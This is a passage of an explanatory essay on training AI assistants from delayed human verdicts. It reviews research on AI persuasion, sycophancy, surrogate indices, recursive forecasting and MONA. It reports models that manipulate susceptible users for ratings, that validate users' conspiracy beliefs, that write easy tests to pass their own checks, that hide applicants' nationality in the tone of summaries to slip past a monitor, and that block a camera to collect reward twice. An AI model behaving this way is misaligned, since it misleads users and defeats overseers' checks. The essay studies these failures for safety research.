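Here a is the agent's action and ā is a default action, such as giving the shopper a plain list of specifications. The ordinary score for the 4K television is 0.8, because the chatbot has persuaded the shopper. The path-specific score is −1, because it uses the opinion the shopper would have had after reading the list. Persuasion also led to the purchase, so a stricter version would also use what the unpersuaded shopper would have bought. If the shopper would have bought nothing, the score is 0. Under either version, the chatbot gains nothing from talking the shopper out of 8K.

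The calculation has to use a model, because nobody can observe the same shopper both with and without the conversation. This is manageable when the shopper is choosing a television, but after a year of daily conversations, a developer would have to guess what the user would have come to want without them. The developer could learn how preferences change on average without the assistant by studying a randomly chosen group of people who didn't use it, but not how a particular user's would have changed.

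The method also doesn't prevent all harmful influence. An agent with no reason to change someone's mind can still do so as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's original preferences may favor harmful influence, as the unhappy poet's did. The method would also give a therapist or a teacher no credit for much of what makes them useful.

### Deciding which influence is legitimate

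A developer who wants to reward good influence needs a way to recognise it. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws a common distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which deceives them. A developer can't tell the two apart from the rewards alone. Carroll and colleagues show that the numbers in Bob's example could also describe other situations, including some in which the influence seems desirable. Someone who dreads exercise until a coach gets them to like it could have the same scores as Bob.

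The agent's aim is also a poor test. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. An AI that provided facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered belief by 11.6 points, about as much as one that was trying to persuade. An AI that had to argue without facts lowered it by 3.8 points. An assistant that simply informs people will therefore change many of their opinions, which a rule against changing θ would forbid.

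Asking people whether the AI treated them fairly doesn't work well either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for it or against it. Both kinds of AI changed people's beliefs substantially. The people whose AI promoted the theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI.

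Checking the claims worked better than relying on the listeners. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy theories, and later corrections reversed the false beliefs. But an adviser can still mislead a client with carefully selected true statements, and fact-checking can't test advice like "you should care less about money" because it isn't a factual claim.

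### What happened in real conversations

In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Some of the models learned to manipulate users for better ratings, and they could learn to target mainly the most susceptible users. In April 2025 OpenAI had trouble with its models flattering users, and researchers then began to look for harm in ordinary use.

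The largest such study is *Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, which covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for three risks: that users will adopt false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Claude models classified the conversations, and more than 95 percent of their labels fell within one severity level of a human's.

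Severe risk was rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. At least a moderate risk of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

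Claude most often validated something the user already suspected, and the user then built on that validation. It seldom invented a falsehood. In some of the worst conversations, people described ordinary events such as technical glitches as signs of a plot against them, and Claude confirmed their interpretation. Many users directly asked for this kind of confirmation, so an assistant that gave people what they asked for would have done much the same.

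Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found evidence that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 720) and evidence that users had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent (about 270). Their descriptions of what happened to these users are based on two groups of about 50 cases each.

One group had sent partners, relatives and romantic interests messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". The other group had come to believe in conspiracies or other distorted accounts of reality. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result, but most said they still believed and expressed no regret.

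Hindsight would probably work for the people who sent the messages. They saw the result, still had their own standards, and disliked it. It might fail for the believers, because the conversation had changed the beliefs they would use to interpret the result. Someone who thinks a relative is part of a plot may see the end of that relationship as a lucky escape and thank the assistant for it.

The ratings fit this account. They come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025.

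| What the conversation contained | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|
| A moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs of a value judgement or action against the user's own values | Well below average |

The low ratings in the last row partly result from how that category was defined, since expressions of regret were among the signs used to identify it. The high ratings for false beliefs are more informative, but users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more sceptical reply.

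Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time, so their figures would leave out anyone who regretted a message the next day but never told Claude, and anyone who stopped believing in a plot a month later. The study had about 50 cases in each group, all from one company's product, so it can't show how often hindsight would correct a user's opinion.

The researchers also tested whether a reward model favors these replies, as users do. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard Anthropic reward model to choose among them. The rate of disempowering answers among those chosen didn't change much as the number of options grew. Raw thumbs-up ratings might amplify the problem, but this reward model neither amplified nor corrected it.

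### How far an AI can change someone's mind

Two experiments give very different impressions of how persuasive AI is. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up.

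| Experiment | What the AI did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Argued openly about a policy in one conversation | 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, and 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Asked for a donation from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more, with no detectable effect on a new donation about 4.5 months later |
| Velez and colleagues | Argued openly about a policy in one conversation | Equivalent to 21 percentage points on a two-way policy question |
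| Velez and colleagues | Argued covertly for eight weeks | Equivalent to 1 percentage point on the same question |

The two teams' points measure different things, so the fair comparison is within each experiment. Velez and colleagues' open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times the covert argument's effect of 0.034.

In the other experiment, the AI competed against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Its advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12 and only matched the debaters.

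People were poor at noticing which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

An AI system that shapes its own judge would more often resemble the covert chatbot, because few users set out to debate whether their assistant is good, so the one-point result is reassuring. Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over outside them.

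But an economic policy may come up only occasionally in eight weeks, whereas an assistant's work comes up every time someone uses it. People may also have firmer opinions about the economy than about whether last month's advice was good. Neither experiment measured how much an assistant could raise its own later ratings.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions with AI advisers, some of which had hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. In financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, these instructions raised the share of people who preferred an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points. Yet 87 percent of participants called one kind of misleading adviser helpful and 79 percent called the other helpful, compared with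 97.5 percent for the neutral adviser. Participants gave these ratings before experiencing any results, so later ratings might have been harsher.

Delaying the judgment may help because influence fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 14 percent remained after a median of ten months. These figures suggest a quick drop followed by a slow decline.

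Repeated conversations could renew the effect as it fades. Suppose an assistant has one persuasive conversation with a user each month, and each has the same initial effect. If 40 percent of the effect survives each month, the total levels off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. If 82 percent survives, which would leave 14 percent after ten months, it levels off at about 5.6 times. Repeated arguments probably lose some force, so these multiples are likely too high. But a developer gains little by waiting for influence to fade if the assistant keeps talking to the user.

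### Leaders and the standards voters use

Politicians have long had the same opportunity. They can draw attention to the subjects on which they look good, or change what voters want.

Drawing people's attention to a subject can give it more weight in their overall judgment, an effect political scientists call priming. Suppose voters rate a president 8 out of 10 on the economy and 3 on foreign policy. With equal weights, the overall rating is 5.5. If attention to the economy raises its weight to 0.8, the overall rating rises to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about either subject. Even a small prompt can have this effect. In the allocator game, a question about satisfaction was enough to make recent payments count for more.

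A national survey was under way in November 1986 when news broke that officials had diverted money from Iranian arms sales to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. Jon Krosnick and Donald Kinder (1990) found that people's opinions about intervention in Central America were much more closely related to their ratings of Ronald Reagan after the news than before. This shows that the weight people give an issue can change quickly, but not that leaders can control it, since the change went against Reagan's wishes.

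Gabriel Lenz's book *Follow the Leader?* (2012) challenges much of the evidence for priming on policy issues. Lenz used surveys with repeated interviews of the same people. When an issue became prominent, few voters switched to the politician who shared their view of it. More often, they adopted the view of the politician they already supported, which changed the standard they judged by. In a survey with only one interview per person, this can look like priming, because opinions and votes line up more closely in both cases.

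Lenz also found that voters judge politicians by their performance. A leader may be able to persuade supporters to want a particular trade policy, but persuading them not to mind a recession seems harder.

Experiments by David Broockman and Daniel Butler (2017) provide stronger evidence that leaders can change standards, because real American state legislators took part. The legislators sent constituents letters with randomly assigned content, some stating positions the recipients opposed. In a later, seemingly unrelated telephone survey, constituents had often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little justification for it. Those who had disagreed beforehand didn't rate the legislator any lower.

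Users who trust an AI assistant might likewise defer to it about what good advice looks like. If the pattern in voting holds, the risk would be greatest where users have no firm standard of their own, such as for how ambitious a career plan should be. It would be smallest for outcomes that hurt however they are described, such as losing a job.

A developer could look for this by asking users what they want before they start, randomly assigning them to one of two versions of the assistant, and asking again later. If one group's wishes changed more than the other's and it also gave higher ratings, those ratings might reflect lower expectations instead of better results. The developer could also score both groups' results against their original wishes, although this would penalize an assistant that gave someone a good reason to want something else.

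## How to train on a verdict that takes months or years

Suppose a developer asks users in January what they want from an AI career adviser, then asks them in December how well its advice served those wishes. By then the developer may have replaced the model, so even an accurate verdict can arrive too late to improve it.

Late verdicts are also scarce. A user who has 200 conversations with the adviser could rate each one on the spot, but gives only one verdict on the whole year. Suppose yearly ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and the developer gives half the users a version that handles one kind of question better. If this adds 0.1 to the average yearly rating, the developer needs about 1,600 users for the effect to be twice its standard error. If it adds 0.01, the developer needs about 160,000.

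Developers have four main ways around these problems. They can correct rewards as results come in, predict the verdict from early signs, build a chain of short forecasts, or have someone approve each step in advance and ignore the results.

### Rewarding now and correcting later

A developer can give each answer a provisional reward and correct it later. One contributor expected Cotra's fictional company to do this, revising every reward slightly rather than just punishing the worst mistakes.

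Suppose an agent emails a supplier to ask for a lower price. The email is polite, so it gets a provisional reward of 0.5. The developer raises the reward to 0.9 if the supplier agrees a week later, or lowers it to −1 if the supplier cancels the contract. A model that has already learned from the 0.5 needs a second update for the difference, +0.4 or −1.5.

Corrections become less useful as the model changes. If the old model sent such an email 20 percent of the time and the current one sends it 5 percent of the time, importance weighting, a standard adjustment, gives the old case a quarter of its original weight. If the current model does something the old one never did, the old records contain no evidence about it.

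The developer can also use the corrected ratings to train a reward model, which can then score the answers of later AI systems. A verdict that arrives in December would then still be useful even if the developer had retired the original model in June. But the reward model would have been trained on the original model's mistakes, and later systems may make different ones.

Uneven corrections can make training favour mistakes that nobody notices. Suppose two kinds of bad advice each get a provisional reward of 0.8 but should get 0.2, and users discover half the mistakes of the first kind and none of the second. After corrections, the first kind averages 0.5 and the second still averages 0.8. The agent also gains from influencing the user for as long as the developer keeps revising its rewards.

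### Predicting the verdict from early signs

Doctors who can't wait years to learn whether a cancer treatment prolongs life sometimes measure tumour size instead. Such a stand-in is called a surrogate. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, proposed combining several surrogates into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Applied to the career adviser, the method would work like this:

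1. The developer collects records of past users, including their early signs, such as job applications and interviews in the first month, and their ratings a year later.
2. A statistical model learns to predict the yearly rating from the early signs. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. The developer randomly assigns new users to the current adviser or a new version, and records their early signs.
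4. The difference between the two groups' average predictions is the estimated effect on the yearly rating.

Suppose that among past users each extra application went with a yearly rating 0.02 higher, and each extra interview with one 0.3 higher. If the new version leads to 5 more applications and 0.5 more interviews per user, its predicted effect is:

5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25

The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that the new version affects the final rating only through the early signs. If the developer already knows a user's applications and interviews, also knowing which version the user had should not improve the prediction. The assumption fails if, for example, the new version wins interviews by exaggerating people's qualifications, and some of them later lose their jobs when employers find out. If these job losses lower the average yearly rating by 0.5, the true effect is −0.25,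 but the index still predicts +0.25.

The method also assumes that the early signs mean the same thing for new users as they did for past ones. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them were more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement can attract many more clicks without making anyone want the product, so predicting its sales from clicks would give too high an estimate. Adding a second sign, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error but may not remove it.

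Nobody can test the surrogacy assumption in an experiment before its long-term results arrive. If the assumption fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data are consistent with any true effect. An outcome with limits, such as a five-star rating, restricts how wrong the prediction can be.

In a later version of the paper, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomised trial of 5,445 people had shown that the programme raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from the early ones, using records of 13,725 people in three other places to learn how the two were related.

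| Quarters of early data | Effect predicted by the surrogate index | Average effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |
| 24 | 6.4 points | 8.5 points |

With a year and a half of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, while the average effect over those 18 months was nearly twice as large. But with only one quarter of data, the index was about a sixth of the true effect, and a researcher without the long-term results would not have known how long to wait. The nine-year average also includes the early quarters, so it is easier to predict than a verdict given only at the end. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in many studies, but no such library exists yet for AI advice.

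### What online platforms have learned

Companies that recommend videos, posts and products have faced this problem for years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. A typical task for these platforms is to use a week of clicks, comments and return visits to predict how a change in ranking will affect the number of daily users in six months. Sigerson and colleagues note that developers may face a similar problem when they adjust a chatbot.

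The experts mostly agreed that changes that help in the short run rarely hurt in the long run. In 200 tests at Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched decisions made after two months 95 percent of the time. An earlier paper on Netflix's tests, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), concluded that being able to run more tests outweighed the extra reliability of long ones. But two months is short compared with a career, and Netflix may not have published all its results.

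Reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of what people saw:

- Facebook removed some of the quality controls from one group's feed, including a measure against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.
- YouTube gave "trashy" videos a lower ranking. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, then recovered and rose above the comparison group's by three months.
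- Microsoft's search engine, Bing, deliberately gave some users worse results. They put more effort into refining their searches at first, but gradually came back less often.

A developer who trusted the early figures would have made the wrong choice in the first two cases. In the third, the extra searching looked like engagement but was caused by failure. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) uses the term "surrogate paradox" for a similar case, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

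Old records can also exaggerate the value of an early sign. People with plenty of free time may use a service often this week and still be using it next year, but persuading a busy person to visit more this week won't give them more free time. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, predictions from records of ordinary use were often wrong and sometimes in the wrong direction. Sigerson and colleagues therefore prefer surrogates learned from past long-term experiments, though few companies have run enough of them.

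Measuring the same outcome over a shorter period often gives a surrogate that is hard to beat, but *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports an exception. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index became indistinguishable from those based on actual 18-month revenue. By contrast, a policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy.

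### Return visits as a stand-in for satisfaction

Return visits are an appealing surrogate for a delayed verdict on an AI assistant, because they are easy to count and people have some reason to come back to a useful product. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) explains that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI says it cares more about whether users did what they came to do than about clicks or time spent. After the flattering GPT-4o update, it also promised better measures of long-term usefulness. OpenAI doesn't say in the statement that it trains its models to increase return visits.

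An assistant that takes three visits to solve a tax problem gets more return visits than one that solves it in a single visit, even though its work is worse. Someone may also come back because they have become lonely or lost confidence in their own judgement. A person who stops asking for relationship advice may have given up on the assistant or may no longer need the advice.

The workshop's experts estimated that a change in the ranking of social media posts takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect builds up smoothly, a one-week test would show only about 15 percent of it. Short tests also include too many heavy users and can miss people who rarely open the product.

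Training a model to increase return visits is riskier than using return visits to compare two finished models. One workshop participant described a company that finds a link between users' activity after 7 days and after 60, then sends everyone a notification every 7 days. The notifications raise 7-day activity, but for a reason unrelated to its original link with 60-day activity. A model can learn a similar shortcut during training without anyone planning it, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned repetitive farewells from heart reactions.

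A developer can check for this by keeping some users on each version for a year and comparing their real verdicts with the predicted ones. Sigerson and colleagues consider even a few long experiments very valuable. But the check covers only the tested versions, and further training can make the predicted verdicts diverge from the real ones again.

### Forecasting the next forecast

A capable model may be able to predict a late verdict without a statistical index, but it is hard to train the model to use that ability if all its rewards come soon after it answers. In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun imagines a model called Requiem that forecasts very well up to a month ahead. Its training rewarded accuracy on questions that resolved within a month, but rewarded longer forecasts for looking convincing at the time. When someone asks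 in August about a presidential election in November, Requiem gives a polished but poor forecast.

Arun's solution is to break the long forecast into short ones:

1. On August 7, the model predicts what it will say on September 7 about its October forecast.
2. On September 7, it predicts what it will say on October 7 about the election. This answer determines the reward for the August one.
3. On October 7, it predicts the winner, which determines the September reward.
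4. On November 7, the real result determines the October reward.

Each answer gets its reward within about a month. The October model does best by predicting the real winner, so the September model does best by predicting an accurate October forecast, and so on back to August. A developer could use a similar chain to predict a client's verdict on a year of advice, even if the developer replaced the model several times during the year.

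The procedure resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which a system adjusts each prediction towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the prediction in the current situation, V(s′) is the next prediction, r is any reward received in between, γ is the discount factor, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose a model predicts a 60 percent chance that a client will approve in December, and a month later raises this to 70 percent. If α is 0.1, with no reward in between and no discounting, the first prediction moves from 60 to 61 percent.

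Learning from real verdicts this way can be slow. If every forecast starts at 50 percent and the first client approves, only the last forecast moves, to 55 percent. With the second client, the second-to-last forecast moves to 50.5 percent. If there are twelve monthly forecasts, the first one doesn't move until the twelfth client. Arun hopes to avoid most of this wait, because the aim is to get honest effort from a model that can already forecast well. The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unknown whether models would respond as intended.

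Errors can also build up along the chain. If a model expects each later forecast to be 2 points too optimistic, twelve steps could add 24 points of bias. Training should reduce the bias, because each mistake shows up at the next step. But the chain needs a trustworthy result at the end, or the forecasts could agree with each other without being accurate. The model also has to believe that the developer will give the rewards as described.

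Forecasts can also change the results they predict. Arun imagines AI companies asking a model whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules. The model predicts that they won't, so each company speeds up and the forecast comes true. Similarly, a client who hears that they will probably regret a career change might give up on it too early.

Arun's warning against using the forecasts as a training target is the most important limit for hindsight approval. A developer might want to reward an AI adviser whenever the chain predicts a good verdict. Arun calls recursive forecasting "pretty fragile to optimization pressure" of this kind, because the adviser could learn to tamper with whatever the final verdict measures. An accurate forecaster would then give high scores to advice that leads to a manipulated verdict. The forecaster might also learn to cooperate with its later versions to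 make rewards easier to earn, though Arun is unsure how serious this risk is. Forecasts therefore seem safer for comparing finished models or choosing cases to investigate than for supplying the reward.

### Approving each step in advance

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, avoids the late verdict altogether by relying on an overseer's foresight. The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is in the total that training tries to increase:

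Ordinary score for a step = reward now + discounted rewards for all later steps

MONA score for a step = reward now + overseer's approval

*MONA* tested this in three settings where an agent can game its reward over several steps. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for software, then wrote the software and got a reward for passing its own tests. The overseer checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy tests and poor software that passed them. With MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

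The second setting involved loan applications. The researchers invented data in which an applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning nationality, then decide using only the summary. Ordinary training produced better decisions than cash flow alone allowed, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The model had learned to convey it through tone. For a Welsh teacher with expenses just below her income, the summary praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned that she had very little money left over. The MONA model made the right decision about 70 percent of the time, and changing the nationality made no difference.

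In the third, a simple agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, so an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the figures from the original team's released data and adds a test with a less reliable overseer.

| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
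|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with an overseer that had to learn what to approve | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last agent didn't cheat, but it rarely did anything useful. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so its low score may be due more to too little training than to a bad overseer. A single toy game also can't show how well a learned overseer would work for career advice.

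MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision after each summary, and used the result of that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone again, because this steered the frozen copy towards profitable decisions. *MONA* presents this as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail. Simulated hindsight removed the reward for lying to a shopper, but in a longer task it can reward an early step that sets up a later trick.

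MONA has the opposite weakness. It can't stop a trick that takes only one step, such as overselling a television, because the overseer judges the claim before seeing the result. A developer might therefore use real results to catch false claims, and use approval given in advance for long projects in which an agent could tamper with the results.

One compromise is to train on rewards for the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. In the camera game, a longer horizon made cheating more likely, but it also helped the agent do the task when the overseer's judgement was poor.

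### Who has to see ahead

The strongest objection to MONA is that it requires the human, rather than the agent, to predict which actions will turn out well. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made this objection to short-horizon training in general in 2020. With ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer only has to recognise a good result, and the algorithm reinforces the actions that led to it. For example, a program can easily check who has won a game of Go. Training the AI system AlphaGo by approving every move in advance would have required someone who understood the game better than the champions it went on to beat.

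*MONA* accepts much of this. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game of a 2016 match looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent probably wouldn't learn such a move, because the overseer wouldn't approve it. If the overseer's approvals accurately measure how well an expert would do after each step, the agent will do at least as well as the expert, but it may never find the best strategy. The researchers designed MONA for AI systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for current systems, whose cheating they expect people can detect and correct.

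Defenders of short-horizon training reply that somebody has to predict long-term results, since nobody can wait a century to rate one action. They would rather have the overseer do it than an agent whose aims they don't trust. The overseer can get help from forecasters, research teams or other AI systems, and judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. This is a good reply for plans that the agent can explain, but it is weaker for a year of personal advice, where the experts may not know what will help either.

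Ngo also doubted that short-horizon training makes an agent think only about the short term. For any set of approvals M, a developer could write an ordinary reward R that favours the same choices:

R = M(this step) − γ × M(best next step)

If this step has an approval of 5, the best next step has 4, and γ is 1, the equivalent reward is 1. An agent that maximizes the sum of these rewards over a whole task will choose the same steps as one that always takes the step with the highest approval. So if approval depends on the distant future, a successful agent may still learn to think about the distant future to predict approval.

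The reply is that a small error in a reward for results can reward an extreme plan, such as seizing a company's accounts to meet a profit target. A person who approves each action would probably object when the agent tried to take the accounts. Ngo answered that a person who could spot the problem could just as well penalise it in an ordinary reward. That is true of dangers people notice. But *MONA*'s loan experiment gives some support for approving each action, because MONA used the same rewards as ordinary training and prevented a trick that the monitor missed.

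Another suggestion is to apply hindsight approval to individual actions, by waiting until a task is over and then rating each step separately. This makes the overseer's job easier. But if the early steps mislead the overseer about the final result, they will all get high ratings, and training will reinforce the whole scheme.

*MONA* acknowledges that even under strict MONA, an agent could acquire long-term aims in some other way and use a single approved step to commit itself to a plan. The agent also still benefits from making each step look good to the overseer.

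| Method | Delay before training | Dependence on human foresight | Incentive to influence later verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward now and correct later | None for the first reward, but the full wait for the final one | High at first, then lower as results arrive | Strong, because later verdicts change the reward |
| Surrogate index | Days to months, once past long-term data exist | Moderate, because people choose the signs and judge whether old patterns still hold | Indirect, because the agent gains by improving the early signs |
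| Recursive forecasting | One link in the chain, such as a month | Low, because the model makes the forecasts | Limited for a model that only forecasts, but strong for an agent trained on the forecasts |
| MONA | None | High throughout | None from the training reward, though the agent gains by impressing the overseer now |
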